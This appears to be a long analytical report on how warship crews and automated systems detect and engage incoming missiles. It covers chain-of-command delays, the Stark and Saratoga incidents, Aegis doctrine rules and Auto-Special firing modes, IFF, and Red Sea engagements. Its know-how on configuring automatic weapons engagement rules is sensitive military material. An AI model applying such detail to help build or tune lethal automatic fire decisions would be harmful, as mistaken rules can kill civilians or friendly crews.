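The attack killed 37 sailors. One report failed to reach the tactical action officer, but passing it on immediately would probably have changed little, because the missile was almost at the ship and the close-in gun was still on standby. The more serious mistake came two minutes earlier, when the lookout saw the launch and didn't recognise it. If the crew had taken 30 seconds from that moment to report, decide and fire, they would have finished about a minute and a half before the hit.

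*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (Sharp, 1987) gives the Navy's findings, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that September with changes by other senior officers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp blamed serious deficiencies in command. He concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

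Hilger draws a different lesson from Stark and Sheffield, arguing that people "simply cannot cope" with the speed of future naval combat. He may be right about a Mach 3 missile, which leaves a crew very little time. But the two attacks are poor evidence for his claim, since both ships had several minutes of warning before subsonic missiles hit them. They show that a crew can waste the time it has.

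Hilger also cites a historical count by Wayne Hughes, a retired captain who wrote about naval tactics. Warships that put up no defence against a missile attack had a 68 percent chance of being hit, compared with 26 percent for those that defended themselves credibly. Some of that gap may reflect better warning or better equipment on the ships that fought back. Still, the count fits what happened to Sheffield and Stark, whose crews fired nothing at the missiles.

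An automatic gun might have saved Stark even if no one noticed the launch, but only if someone had already set it to fire by itself. The crew didn't think they were in enough danger that night to do so.

### USS Saratoga and the Muavenet, 1992

Disbelief and inattention make a crew do too little, but a crew can also fire when its officers don't intend it to. In October 1992, the American carrier USS Saratoga and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet were on opposing sides in a NATO exercise in the Aegean. Saratoga's officers wanted only a rehearsal, but her crew fired two live Sea Sparrow anti-aircraft missiles, which hit Muavenet and killed five of the destroyer's crew, including the captain.

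A US federal appeals court described the sequence in a 1997 ruling on a lawsuit brought by Turkish sailors. An officer in Saratoga's combat direction center, the carrier's version of a CIC, decided to simulate a missile attack on the opposing ships, and the captain agreed. Officers had the Sea Sparrow team woken without notice and told them to carry out the attack. Some of the team were never told that it was a drill. During the drill, an operator gave the command "arm and tune". The people at the missile consoles took this as an instruction to prepare live missiles. The supervising officers didn't realise that it meant a live firing and let the sequence continue.

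Some of the people who needed to know that the attack was only a simulation had not been told. Delay played no part in this, since the ship was under no threat and the officers could have stopped to ask questions at any point. Everyone heard the words correctly, so a repeat-back would have produced "arm and tune" again, and both sides would have taken it as confirmation of what they already believed. In the five-relay calculation, where each message is either intact or garbled, "arm and tune" would have counted as intact.

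The accident also suggests that extra approvals do not necessarily make a shot safer. The captain had approved a simulated attack. People operated the system at every stage of the firing and had several chances to stop the launch, but no one who knew it was a drill also knew that the missiles were live.

### What the Navy measured about team communication

After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers watched teams work through simulated air attacks and scored their teamwork on how members exchanged information, how clearly they phrased messages, how they helped and corrected each other, and how they led. Clear phrasing included the use of standard terms, which Saratoga's missile team and its supervisors had lacked.

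Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty ran one of the programme's experiments on communication and published it in 1999. They divided twelve teams of military officers into three groups and tested each team in a simulated CIC before and after training, under lower and higher stress. The first group learned to recognise the signs of stress and to respond by offering information before anyone asked for it. The second had the same training, and its team leaders also gave short summaries of the situation at regular intervals. The third group had neither this training nor the summaries.

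The main measure of communication was the anticipation ratio, the number of times people pass on information divided by the number of times they ask for it. If a TAO receives 12 reports and asks four questions, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means people supply more of what their colleagues need without being asked. After training, the trained teams performed better than before and better than the untrained teams, and they relied more on volunteered information.

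The size of the improvement is uncertain because each condition had only about four teams, and one unusually good team could make a large difference. The anticipation ratio also measures messages rather than time. As a rough estimate from the chain at the start of this section, a question takes five seconds to ask and six to interpret, so an unprompted report could save about 11 seconds. For the faster missile, that is roughly the difference between a hit on the ship and an intercept about 4.5 km away.

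Volunteering information also takes up the TAO's time, because the TAO has to listen to every report, including those that turn out not to matter. If a team responds to stress by telling the TAO everything, the report about the missile may have to wait behind the others.

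## One central controller or a crew with more delegated authority

The crew spends 19 of the chain of command's 30 seconds saying the order, repeating it back and interpreting it. A central controller would save all of that time, because a single computer would both detect the missile and fire. Crew members allowed to act without waiting for an order might save most of it too.

### The case for a central controller

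If a central controller launched an interceptor two seconds after detecting the 850 m/s missile, the interceptor would meet the missile 12 km from the ship. A crew using the 30-second chain couldn't stop that missile.

A controller could also choose several actions together. A ship under attack can launch interceptors and decoys, turn and change speed, and one action can spoil another. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* that a decoy that fools one missile can draw a second missile off the decoy it was already following and cause it to hit the ship. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, give the example of a ship that may have to turn to give a weapon a clear line of sight. The new course must not cause a collision, and the ship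 must have enough power and propulsion for the manoeuvre.

Today officers in the CIC and on the bridge settle this by talking. If the ship turns at an illustrative two degrees a second, a 30-degree turn takes 15 seconds. A controller could have the ship on its new course 17 seconds after detecting the missile. If the order went through the 30-second chain first, the ship would finish turning 45 seconds after detection, and the faster missile would already have hit.

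A shared picture of the situation would also prevent some misunderstandings. On USS Saratoga, the supervisors thought they were running a drill while the missile team prepared live weapons. A central controller could have applied a single drill setting to every launcher.

The systems engineers have tried so far are less unified than this. Dstl's Intelligent Ship project connected separate programs for navigation, power, damage control and air defence, and used another program, an arbiter, to settle conflicts between them. Tate and Cooke suggest arranging arbiters in layers, so that one chooses between two navigation plans and a higher one ranks the results by, for example, available power. Someone still has to set the arbiters' priorities. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) reports that no single program held the mission's priorities in the project's second phase, so some programs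 had to infer them from the command's stated aim or the state of damage control.

### Removing relays but keeping the people

The delay shows that passing orders by voice is slow, but a navy can cut much of the talking without replacing anyone.

Under command by negation, the weapons coordinator fires without waiting for the TAO and reports at the same time, so the report no longer delays the shot. But the TAO has very little time to object. If the coordinator starts a five-second report while entering a command that takes three seconds, the interceptor launches before the report ends. Against a fast missile, the coordinator in effect decides alone, and the TAO can stop only the next shot. If the target is a drone that is still minutes away, the coordinator can report first and give the TAO time to forbid the shot.

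The captain can also give orders in advance. At the start of a watch, the captain might tell the coordinator which contacts to engage and with which weapon. The coordinator then only has to check that a contact fits the order, which might take two seconds instead of the five needed to choose a response.

Merging two watch stations removes the conversation altogether. A TAO with a console that can fire doesn't need to explain the order to anybody.

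The table shows how these changes would affect the 30-second chain. The times are illustrative, as before, and the ship detects the missile at 25 km.

| Arrangement | Seconds saved | Delay | First intercept of the 850 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO orders, coordinator repeats back and fires | 0 | 30 s | none |
| Command by negation | 19 | 11 s | 8.0 km |
| TAO and coordinator merged | 19 | 11 s | 8.0 km |
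| Order given in advance | 22 | 8 s | 9.4 km |
| Central controller | 28 | 2 s | 12.0 km |

The savings overlap, so a navy that introduced both command by negation and a merged station would still save only 19 seconds. Reporting directly to the TAO would also save time, but the table leaves this out because the 30-second chain starts when the TAO sees the missile. If a radar operator normally reports to a supervisor, who then tells the TAO, skipping the supervisor saves up to 19 seconds, or 11 if nobody repeats the message back.

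A crew with an order given in advance could fire at the faster missile twice, with the second intercept 2.6 km from the ship. The central controller would also get two shots. Its extra six seconds would move both intercepts farther from the ship but would not allow a third shot. The controller has a clearer advantage when the ship detects the missile late. If the same missile first appears 10 km away, the controller's interceptor would meet it 4.3 km from the ship, while the crew's would meet it at only 1.6 km, inside the 2 km limit assumed earlier.

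Merging stations can also slow a crew down. In the earlier example with a new track every 12.5 seconds, the officer finished with each track an average of 50 seconds after it arrived, including the time it waited in the queue. If the coordinator's work adds two seconds per track, the average rises to 300 seconds. A raid would be over long before the queue reached that average, but the officer would have almost no spare time to catch up when several contacts arrived together.

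Experiments with small groups found a similar problem. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951), Harold Leavitt gave groups of five people a simple puzzle and controlled who could send notes to whom. Groups that sent everything through one person made fewer errors than groups that passed notes around a circle. In later experiments with harder problems, less centralised groups tended to do better. Marvin Shaw reviewed these experiments in *Communication Networks* (1964) and thought that the person in the middle became overloaded. A computer could handle far more messages than that person, so these experiments are better evidence against sending everything through one TAO than against a central controller.

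### What could go wrong with one controller

If a central controller fails, the ship could lose its weapons, decoys and steering together. The usual safeguard is to install spare computers, but computers running the same program share its faults. If each of three computers is down 1 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three are down together only one millionth of the time. But if one failure in ten comes from a fault that stops every copy, the ship has no controller about 0.1 percent of the time, however many spares it carries.

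In 1997, a computer fault spread through the network of the American cruiser USS Yorktown and stopped its engines for more than two hours. Government Computer News reported the following year that a crew member had entered a zero in a database and that a computer had tried to divide by it. A crew can also depend too heavily on one person. On USS Stark, the crew waited for the tactical action officer's permission to arm the chaff launchers, and nobody could find the captain.

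When a controller relies on a single picture of the situation, one error in that picture can affect everything it does. If it mistakes an airliner for an attacker, it might turn the ship, launch decoys and fire. When separate systems disagree, the disagreement warns the crew that one of them is wrong. Designers could keep some of that protection by leaving a weapon such as Phalanx with its own radar. They would also have to test the controller with faulty information, which the Intelligent Ship project had not done by the end of its second phase. Its programs received "clean" simulated data, and the engineers still had trouble because the programs treated time, heading and position differently from one another.

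Consistency may help the enemy too. Cooke and Tate's team used a program that predicted the simulated ship's course with high accuracy from what an opponent could see. They point out that a ship obeying the rules for avoiding collisions is necessarily fairly predictable, and that a ship in combat might ignore those rules. They tested only predictions of the ship's course, so the result doesn't show whether an enemy could predict when the ship would fire or launch decoys.

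An intruder who took over the controller could take over everything it commands. One system might be easier to guard than a dozen, but Cooke and Tate had not yet examined security in detail or settled how such a system would be approved as safe. Crewed ships are vulnerable too, because a false track on a display can fool an officer, though the officer can still telephone a lookout to check.

Battle damage can cut the controller's cables or power. Designers can spread its computers among several compartments and run separate cables between them. They can also let each weapon work alone when cut off, although that makes control less centralized. A crew can carry on by telephone or messenger, but a hit can kill the TAO or fill the CIC with smoke. Software may help with recovery. One program in the Intelligent Ship project recommends what to repair first and estimates how long each repair will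 take, although the team tested it only in simulation.

Removing a person who relays orders also removes someone who might notice a mistake. If two people relay an order, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing that it is wrong and saying so, together they stop 51 percent of mistaken orders. With repeat-backs, they also add 38 seconds, a delay worth accepting for an unidentified aircraft several minutes away but not for the faster missile.

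This check works only if people speak up. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, and nobody aboard spoke up in time to stop it. A navy that removes relays can keep some of the protection by having a second person watch the same display and listen to the same circuit, with authority to call a halt. That person doesn't delay the order unless they object.

### How computer advice has performed

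In one test, a computer placed decoys better than the average human player. Gombolay and colleagues ran the test with Strike Group Defender, a training game in which players launch five types of decoy against ten types of missile. The players worked at a federally funded research centre. Some had professional experience of missile defence, while others had only general knowledge of it.

The program learned by comparing each action a successful player took with the actions the player could have taken instead. The researchers chose 16 scenarios in which at least one player had kept every missile off the ship. They trained the program on a successful game from each of 15 scenarios, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on all 16.

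The program averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the players, and beat the average human score in 12 of the 16 scenarios. The game awards 10,000 points for stopping a missile and deducts 5,000 for a hit, so the difference equals slightly less than stopping one more missile per game instead of letting it hit. The program had learned only from successful games, and the researchers compared it with an average that included failures, so it may not be better than a good player. The game also fixed each decoy's effectiveness against each missile in advance, unlike real combat. The paper's claim of "up to 9.5 times faster" solutions compares a later version with other optimisation software, so it doesn't measure how much time a crew would save.

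Gombolay and colleagues also tested whether nurses in a simulated maternity ward would notice bad advice. The nurses rejected 112 of 127 deliberately bad recommendations, but also 15 of 129 good ones. Some of the bad recommendations were impossible to carry out, which made them easier to spot. A tactical action officer (TAO) would have less time and might face subtler mistakes. A TAO who rejected good advice as often as the nurses did would turn down about one in nine correct recommendations to fire.

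The Royal Navy tested AI advice against live missiles in May 2021, during an exercise off Scotland and Norway. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster carried two programs, Startle and Sycoiea. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, Startle monitors the air picture and raises alerts, while Sycoiea identifies the nearest threat and suggests how to deal with it. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) quotes Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of Lancaster, who said he had identified missiles faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room".

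The two announcements give no reaction times or false-alarm rates, and the crews were in a missile exercise, so they had reason to expect missiles. Brooks's remark is still interesting because he was a junior sailor. Good advice may let someone in his position recognise a missile before the officers do, but the ship gains time only if he can act on what he sees or the officers listen to him.

Dstl later connected Sycoiea to ten other programs in the Intelligent Ship simulation. Experienced officers took posts such as captain, air-warfare officer and marine engineering officer. Cooke and Tate compared runs in which the programs worked as separate aids with runs in which they exchanged information directly. With the programs connected, the officers felt less rushed and generally talked less. But they also seemed less inclined to trust the system, and in the planning and transit runs they understood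 the situation less well.

There were only five runs, and Cooke and Tate call the results "indicative". The officers did the connected runs first, so they may have understood the situation better in the later runs because they had practised. The warning still matters, because an officer who doesn't understand the situation can't tell when to overrule the computer.

In the project's earlier tests, operators checked by voice that the programs were working properly, because their displays gave little confirmation. Engineers built a display to fix this, but the laboratory's servers couldn't run it alongside the other programs in the final test. A controller that removes 19 seconds of speech could therefore add some back if the crew has to keep asking what it is doing.

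In its third phase, the project designed the air-defence team and its software together. Tate and Cooke propose letting the software do more or less depending on the threat, the workload and how much the crew trusts it. They also think operators may sometimes need to take manual control in peacetime to keep up their skills and learn the software's limits.

### What navies are planning to install

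The next British step is smaller than a central controller. Dstl's *Transforming the Royal Navy's electromagnetic warfare capabilities*, published in May 2025, describes new electronic warfare equipment for 21 ships, the first due to be ready for use in 2027. Software will be able to match decoys to threats automatically. Dstl says operators will move "on the loop", but this refers to processing sensor data, not to letting decoys launch unless an operator objects. Most of the ships will also get swivelling decoy launchers, which reduce the need to turn the ship before launching a decoy. This weakens one argument for putting decoys and steering under the same controller.

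In April 2026, U.S. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza described plans to put AI in the centres that direct fleet operations, where it would recommend courses of action to commanders (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). Its advice could help a commander position ships before an attack, but it wouldn't shorten the chain of command inside a destroyer's CIC once a missile appeared.

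*What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, by the retired naval officer Babick, considers the problem from inside one ship. The XO, or executive officer, is the ship's second-in-command. Babick wants software that runs on the ship's own computers without an outside connection, shows the data and uncertainty behind its advice, and fails "loudly enough that watch standers notice". He wants officers to keep the final decision. He works for the technology company EdgeRunner and has experience installing AI on local hardware at sea, so his first demand favours his own line of work. It is still sensible, because an enemy can jam a satellite link and a ship may have to stop transmitting to hide its position.

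Babick also warns that software trained in peacetime may give dangerously inaccurate advice in combat. Tate and Cooke raise the same problem, noting that warships rarely meet serious threats and so collect little data about them. A crew may therefore have to overrule the software or work without it in combat, which is what the navy bought it for.

By then the crew may be out of practice. Babick says satellite navigation weakened the fleet's ability to navigate by the stars within a generation. He expects that a CIC watch relying on AI to match up its radar tracks will struggle when the AI fails in battle. Before any such tool is installed, he would have the XO check that a manual procedure exists and that the watch can carry it out. A crew supervising a central controller would need regular drills with it switched off, whereas a crew working under command by negation practises making decisions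 on every watch. Babick says training time is already scarce.

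## Setting what the weapons may do without an order

At the start of a watch, a captain can tell the weapons coordinator which contacts to engage. The captain can also give this kind of order to the ship's computers. On an Aegis ship, the crew does this by entering rules in advance, called doctrine statements. The computers apply these rules to every contact they track, including kinds that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

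### What a doctrine statement can contain

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. If a contact meets certain conditions, the combat system takes a certain action. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, lists the conditions a crew can use:

- the contact's range, bearing, altitude or position on the map, which lets a crew confine a rule to one area
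- its speed and course, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass to the ship
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater
- its reply to an IFF challenge
- the identity it already has in the system, such as friendly or hostile

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes rules that deal only with identification. One kind sends an IFF challenge to any contact in a chosen area. Another labels contacts as friendly, unknown or hostile, and a "drop-track" rule removes false contacts, such as weather echoes, from the operators' displays. None of these rules can fire a weapon, but they affect what the officers see, so if a drop-track rule removes a real drone, nobody gets the chance to approve a shot at it.

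Under other rules, the system prepares or fires a shot. The table follows the account in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, and adds a detail from CSET about alerts. "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon.

| Mode | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact while the crew works out the shot | No shot |
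| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | No shot |
| Auto SM | Does more of the work and alerts the operator to the threat | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any contact that meets the rule | The ship fires |

Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. A crew can set different modes for different threats. Scharre gives the example of one rule that uses Auto SM against aircraft and another that uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may come with less warning. Within a minute, the same ship can therefore wait for approval to fire at an aircraft and fire at a missile without approval.

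Much of the public information about these modes is old. CSET's description draws on a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 thesis by Calfee, and Montgomery took her list of conditions from a 1987 article. Druggan confirmed in 2021 that crews could still choose auto-special. Watermolen's 2025 article for the Navy leaves out the automatic modes. The rules that ships carry are not public, and current software may offer conditions that these documents don't mention.

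### Switching a rule on and holding fire

Galluch, a Navy captain who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre how crews use the rules. The officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis start writing the rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons they expect to meet. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain, or a tactical action officer (TAO) authorized by the captain in writing, can activate those that control weapons. When the ship reaches the region, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to find out whether ordinary traffic would make the ship fire.

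Galluch prepared separate rules for two situations. In one, the crew has time to evaluate each contact. In the other, which he called saturation, contacts arrive faster than the crew can handle them, and a single button activates the whole group of rules. He thought manual firing worked well against one or two missiles. But a watch of 10 or 12 people may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats, and can miss something coming in.

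He usually kept no weapons rules active, even for months at a time in the Persian Gulf, because he could switch them on in seconds. But someone must first realise that the ship needs them. The officers of USS Stark, who didn't expect an attack, would probably have left such rules switched off too.

The crew also has a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. While its light is red, no voltage can reach the launchers. Turning the key changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. Scharre watched Galluch's sailors use the switch in a simulator. In manual mode they launched a missile in well under a minute, and in Semi-Auto they took less than half as long. In Auto-Special the computer fired within a few seconds of the TAO turning the key, and the TAO then immediately turned the key back to red.

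One visitor measured these times with a watch, and the sailors knew a target was about to appear. The times can still be compared with the earlier limits for missiles detected at 25 km. A manual shot in under a minute would be soon enough against the 306 m/s missile, for which the ship can wait up to 73 seconds, but it could easily be too late against the 850 m/s missile, for which the limit is 25 seconds.

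Montgomery says the switch keeps a human in the loop, even though Aegis can fire without one. That is true if the crew turns the key for each shot, because the ship then won't fire if the tactical action officer freezes. In a raid, the crew would presumably leave the key at green, and Auto-Special would then fire at every contact that met the rule. It is also unclear whether the key would stop Phalanx, because Scharre says that none of the ship's weapons can fire without the key, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical missile launchers.

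The crew can still intervene after a launch, which gives a supervisor more time than the launch delay alone. In the last demonstration, Galluch let Auto-Special fire and then ordered an abort, and the simulated interceptor destroyed itself a few seconds later. If the computer fires two seconds after detecting a missile at 25 km, the interceptor flies for about 20 seconds before it meets the slower missile and 13 seconds before it meets the faster one. An officer who learns in that time that the target is friendly can save it by ordering an abort, but a mistaken abort uses up one of the ship's only two shots at the faster missile.

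### Phalanx and the Ship Self-Defense System

Ships without Aegis can use the Ship Self-Defense System, which connects their existing sensors and weapons. The reason, according to the lesson *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* in the Navy's fire-control course, is that less than a minute passes between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. A crew can set the system to only recommend when to engage and with what. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons, jams the missile's radar, launches decoys or does several of these together, so it is closer to a central controller than Phalanx is.

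Thomas and colleagues (2001), engineers writing in the Johns Hopkins laboratory's journal, add that the system filters radar data to prevent false engagements and can request an IFF challenge. Filtering helps prevent engagements caused by radar errors, such as a contact that isn't there, but not engagements of real, harmless aircraft.

Phalanx works from a simpler rule. According to general descriptions of the gun, its computer mainly checks whether an object is approaching and how fast, and doesn't use IFF. The exact speeds that trigger it are not public. The crew can let the gun fire automatically or make it wait for an operator to press a button, and a hold-fire control stops it. A subsonic missile one nautical mile away arrives in about six seconds, so a supervisor could use the hold-fire control in time only if they were already watching. The more important decision is whether to leave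 the gun on automatic when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Supervised automatic fire is also common in other armed forces. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least 30 countries with such systems to defend bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden for a person to respond to.

### One rule and three contacts

Suppose a ship is patrolling off a hostile coast and its captain has approved this rule in Auto-Special:

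*Fire at any air contact that is within 25 km, is coming from the direction of the coast, is below 100 m, is faster than 240 m/s, will pass within 2 km of the ship and has given no friendly or civilian reply to an IFF challenge.*

The numbers and the three contacts in the table are illustrative. The contacts are a cruise missile, an airliner climbing away from a coastal airport, and a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder.

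| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km, from the coast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Below 100 m | Yes (5 m) | No (3,700 m) | Yes (60 m) |
| Faster than 240 m/s | Yes (306 m/s) | No (190 m/s) | Yes (260 m/s) |
| Will pass within 2 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly or civilian IFF reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Result** | **Ship fires** | **Ship holds fire** | **Ship fires** |

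The airliner fails three of the rule's conditions, and failing any one is enough to protect it. Even if its transponder broke, it would still be too high and too slow to meet the rule. The returning fighter meets every condition, so the weapons will fire on it unless someone stops them. An officer may know from the radio that the fighter is on its way back, but the rule doesn't take that into account. The crew could exempt a corridor for returning aircraft, but a missile might also fly through it.

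The captain may then worry about missiles that dive from a great height, which this rule ignores. Deleting the words "is below 100 m" solves that problem. But an airliner at cruising height flies at about 250 m/s, which is fast enough to meet the speed condition. If its route passes over the ship, only its IFF reply prevents the computer from firing at it. The captain could raise the minimum speed to 300 m/s, but then the ship would ignore a cruise missile flying at 290 m/s.

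All these decisions affect who the ship shoots at, and the crew makes them before any of the contacts appears. If the ship later shoots down the airliner because its transponder failed, the decisive mistake was deleting the altitude limit, perhaps weeks earlier. A supervisor with a few seconds to object might catch the mistake, but only by noticing that this contact differed from those the rule was meant for.

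### Is it better to judge earlier?

People who write a rule before a deployment have time to debate and test it. Scharre thinks this makes Aegis good at carrying out a captain's intentions. He contrasts it with the Army's Patriot missile system in 2003, whose crews could only choose among a few modes with rules that others had written years before.

He also argues that more automation might have saved the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The airliner was on a commercial route and answering IFF, so in his view a system following a well-written rule would not have fired. CSET likewise reports that Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one.

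This argument works for a rule like the one above, which uses the measured altitude and the IFF reply, but a rule can also use the identity a contact already has in the system. If a crew mistakenly labelled an airliner hostile, a rule to fire at all hostile contacts would act on the mistake faster than the crew would.

Rules can also combine in ways that nobody intended. One rule might label as hostile any aircraft from the coast that gives no IFF reply, and another might open fire on anything labelled hostile within 20 km. A crew could have good reasons for each, but together they would shoot down an airliner with a broken transponder. Galluch's crew tested its rules together, which could reveal this problem only if the test included an airliner that gave no IFF reply.

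Montgomery interviewed people who had operated Aegis and found that they didn't trust it enough to let it fire by itself, partly because they didn't understand how the rules interacted. They also knew that weather and coastlines can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones. How often these errors occur is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the operators were too cautious.

She nevertheless thinks that relying on people to catch the machine's errors is becoming more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which Mach 3 missiles hit a destroyer whose crew had kept the weapons switched off. She also acknowledges that an accidental launch there could start a conflict. The story illustrates how a crew could lose a ship by waiting, but it isn't evidence of which mistake is more likely.

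*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Aegis is a partial exception because its crews can rewrite the rules before each deployment, but they can use only the conditions that the designers gave them. If the software can't check a contact against airline timetables, for example, the captain can't include that check in a rule.

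### The Red Sea from 2023

Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea area in late 2023. Warships with crews on watch shot down most of them before they got close. American destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements by 1 February 2024, Military.com reported in *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). USS Carney alone had fought 51 by the end of its time there, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command.

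None of the public accounts gives the modes these ships used. Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that ballistic missiles were so fast that he needed "100% confidence" in his TAOs, watch teams and systems, as Task & Purpose reported. He had evidently delegated a great deal, but his words are consistent with either a TAO approving every shot or a TAO supervising Auto-Special.

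The people on board also had help from technicians ashore, who advised ships on using Aegis. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that Robertson praised these technicians. An essay on the naval affairs site CIMSEC argues that the ships should have been better prepared, because they lacked data on environmental conditions that affect how a ship should fight off missiles. If so, the crews were using settings that people had chosen without some of the relevant facts. They succeeded anyway, although a harder attack might have exposed the problem.

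The best-known close call was on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that this was the gun's first use in the conflict. In *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, Tollast (2024) puts the speed of one such missile at about 1,100 km/h, which would have left five or six seconds before impact.

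At that speed, the missile would have taken about 37 seconds to fly from eight miles away, the closest any earlier missile had come, to one mile. Nobody has said publicly what happened in that time. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), an official declined to tell Military Times why the ship used its gun. Another official told CNN that the attack didn't show the Houthis had become more sophisticated.

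Gravely's crew might have detected the missile late, fired interceptors that missed, or waited too long for a decision to fire. Auto-Special would have helped only with the last of these. It is also unclear whether Phalanx fired automatically. That seems likely with so little time left, but an operator already following the missile could have been ready to fire it manually.

The British destroyer HMS Diamond had a similar experience three weeks earlier, on 9 January. She shot down seven drones, and one came close enough for her to use her guns, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*. A drone is much slower than the missile that approached Gravely, so a last-moment shot at one doesn't necessarily mean the crew had only seconds to think.

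The Red Sea record is good evidence that supervised crews can deal with attacks of this kind, but weaker evidence of how reliably they can do it. Even if all 51 of Carney's engagements had been against missiles aimed at Carney, a ship with a 98 percent chance of stopping each missile would get through that many unharmed more than a third of the time. Its 2 percent failure rate would be four times what Prengaman and colleagues think a ship can accept. To be 95 percent sure that a ship meets their standard of stopping 99.5 percent of missiles, a navy would need to see it stop about 600 in a row.

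The attacks were also relatively easy to defend against in some ways, because many of the weapons were drones and the ships often had minutes between targets. A crew that can approve each shot in those conditions may not be able to when eight supersonic missiles arrive together. A list of missiles stopped also leaves out mistakes, such as USS Gettysburg's shot at an American fighter during the same campaign.

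Peacetime tests don't fill the gap very well. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported in 2018 that it had too little data to assess how well Aegis ships defend themselves, because safety rules limit how close the Navy can fly targets to a crewed ship. In one test that year, USS Mobile Bay intercepted every target in a simulated missile raid, but the targets had not flown as planned, so the test missed its objectives. The Navy planned to supplement live tests with computer models, but these would first need checking against real firings, which are scarce for the same safety reasons.

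### Hormuz, 7 May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Iranian forces attacked the destroyers USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason with missiles, drones and small boats as they passed through the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM said that American forces intercepted the attacks and that no ship was hit (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*).

Iranian state media and military sources gave a very different account, claiming that the Revolutionary Guards had used anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a ship's radar signals. They said the missiles had destroyed the radars on all three ships and that one ship had suffered significant fire damage. In *Iran claims anti-radiation missiles blinded US destroyers in Hormuz*, Aris (2026) found no independent confirmation and pointed out that Iran has a strong incentive to claim damage and the US Navy to deny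 it.

If the American account is correct, three supervised crews withstood a mixed attack in a narrow strait, which is harder than facing one drone at a time in open water. But CENTCOM did not specify in its statement how many missiles were fired, how many arrived together or which modes the weapons were in. The crews might have approved every shot, or they might have activated their saturation rules and watched the weapons fire automatically, so the result could support either human approval or automatic fire.

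Anti-radiation missiles, which Iran may have used, create a problem for both arrangements. A crew can switch off its radar to make the ship harder to find, although Aris notes that some of these missiles store the location of the signal and keep flying toward it. With the radar off, the officers lose most of their information about the attack, and the doctrine statements have few contacts to apply to. Another ship or an aircraft could supply some of the missing tracks, as long as the data link still works.

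## Checking that the target is hostile

Under the example doctrine statement, the ship would have fired on a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. An officer looking at the same display might have approved the same shot. To catch the mistake, the officer needs information that the rule doesn't use, and enough time to act on it.

### How a crew tells friend from enemy

An IFF reply is the best evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Transponders reply in numbered modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III, and Western forces now use an encrypted mode, Mode 5. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that, as a last check before launch, the ship automatically challenges the target, and the missile system will not fire if a valid Mode 5 reply comes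 back.

A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence. Suppose 100 contacts approach a ship over several days, and five of them are hostile and don't reply. If IFF fails for 5 percent of the other 95, about five harmless contacts also stay silent, so a silent contact is hostile about half the time. If a fault raises the failure rate to 30 percent, about 28 harmless contacts stay silent, and a silent contact is hostile only 15 percent of the time. The display looks the same in both cases, so officers who don't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the danger.

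The crew can also look at how the contact is flying. A cruise missile flies low, fast and straight at the ship. But a fighter returning to a carrier also flies towards the fleet and descends, and an airliner leaving a coastal airport may pass over a warship.

The crew can identify the type of an aircraft or missile from its radar signals, though for a missile this is often possible only late in its flight. Flight plans and airline timetables show which aircraft to expect, if the aircraft are on time and the crew has the right plan. Friendly military aircraft report their identity and position over Link 16 while the link is working.

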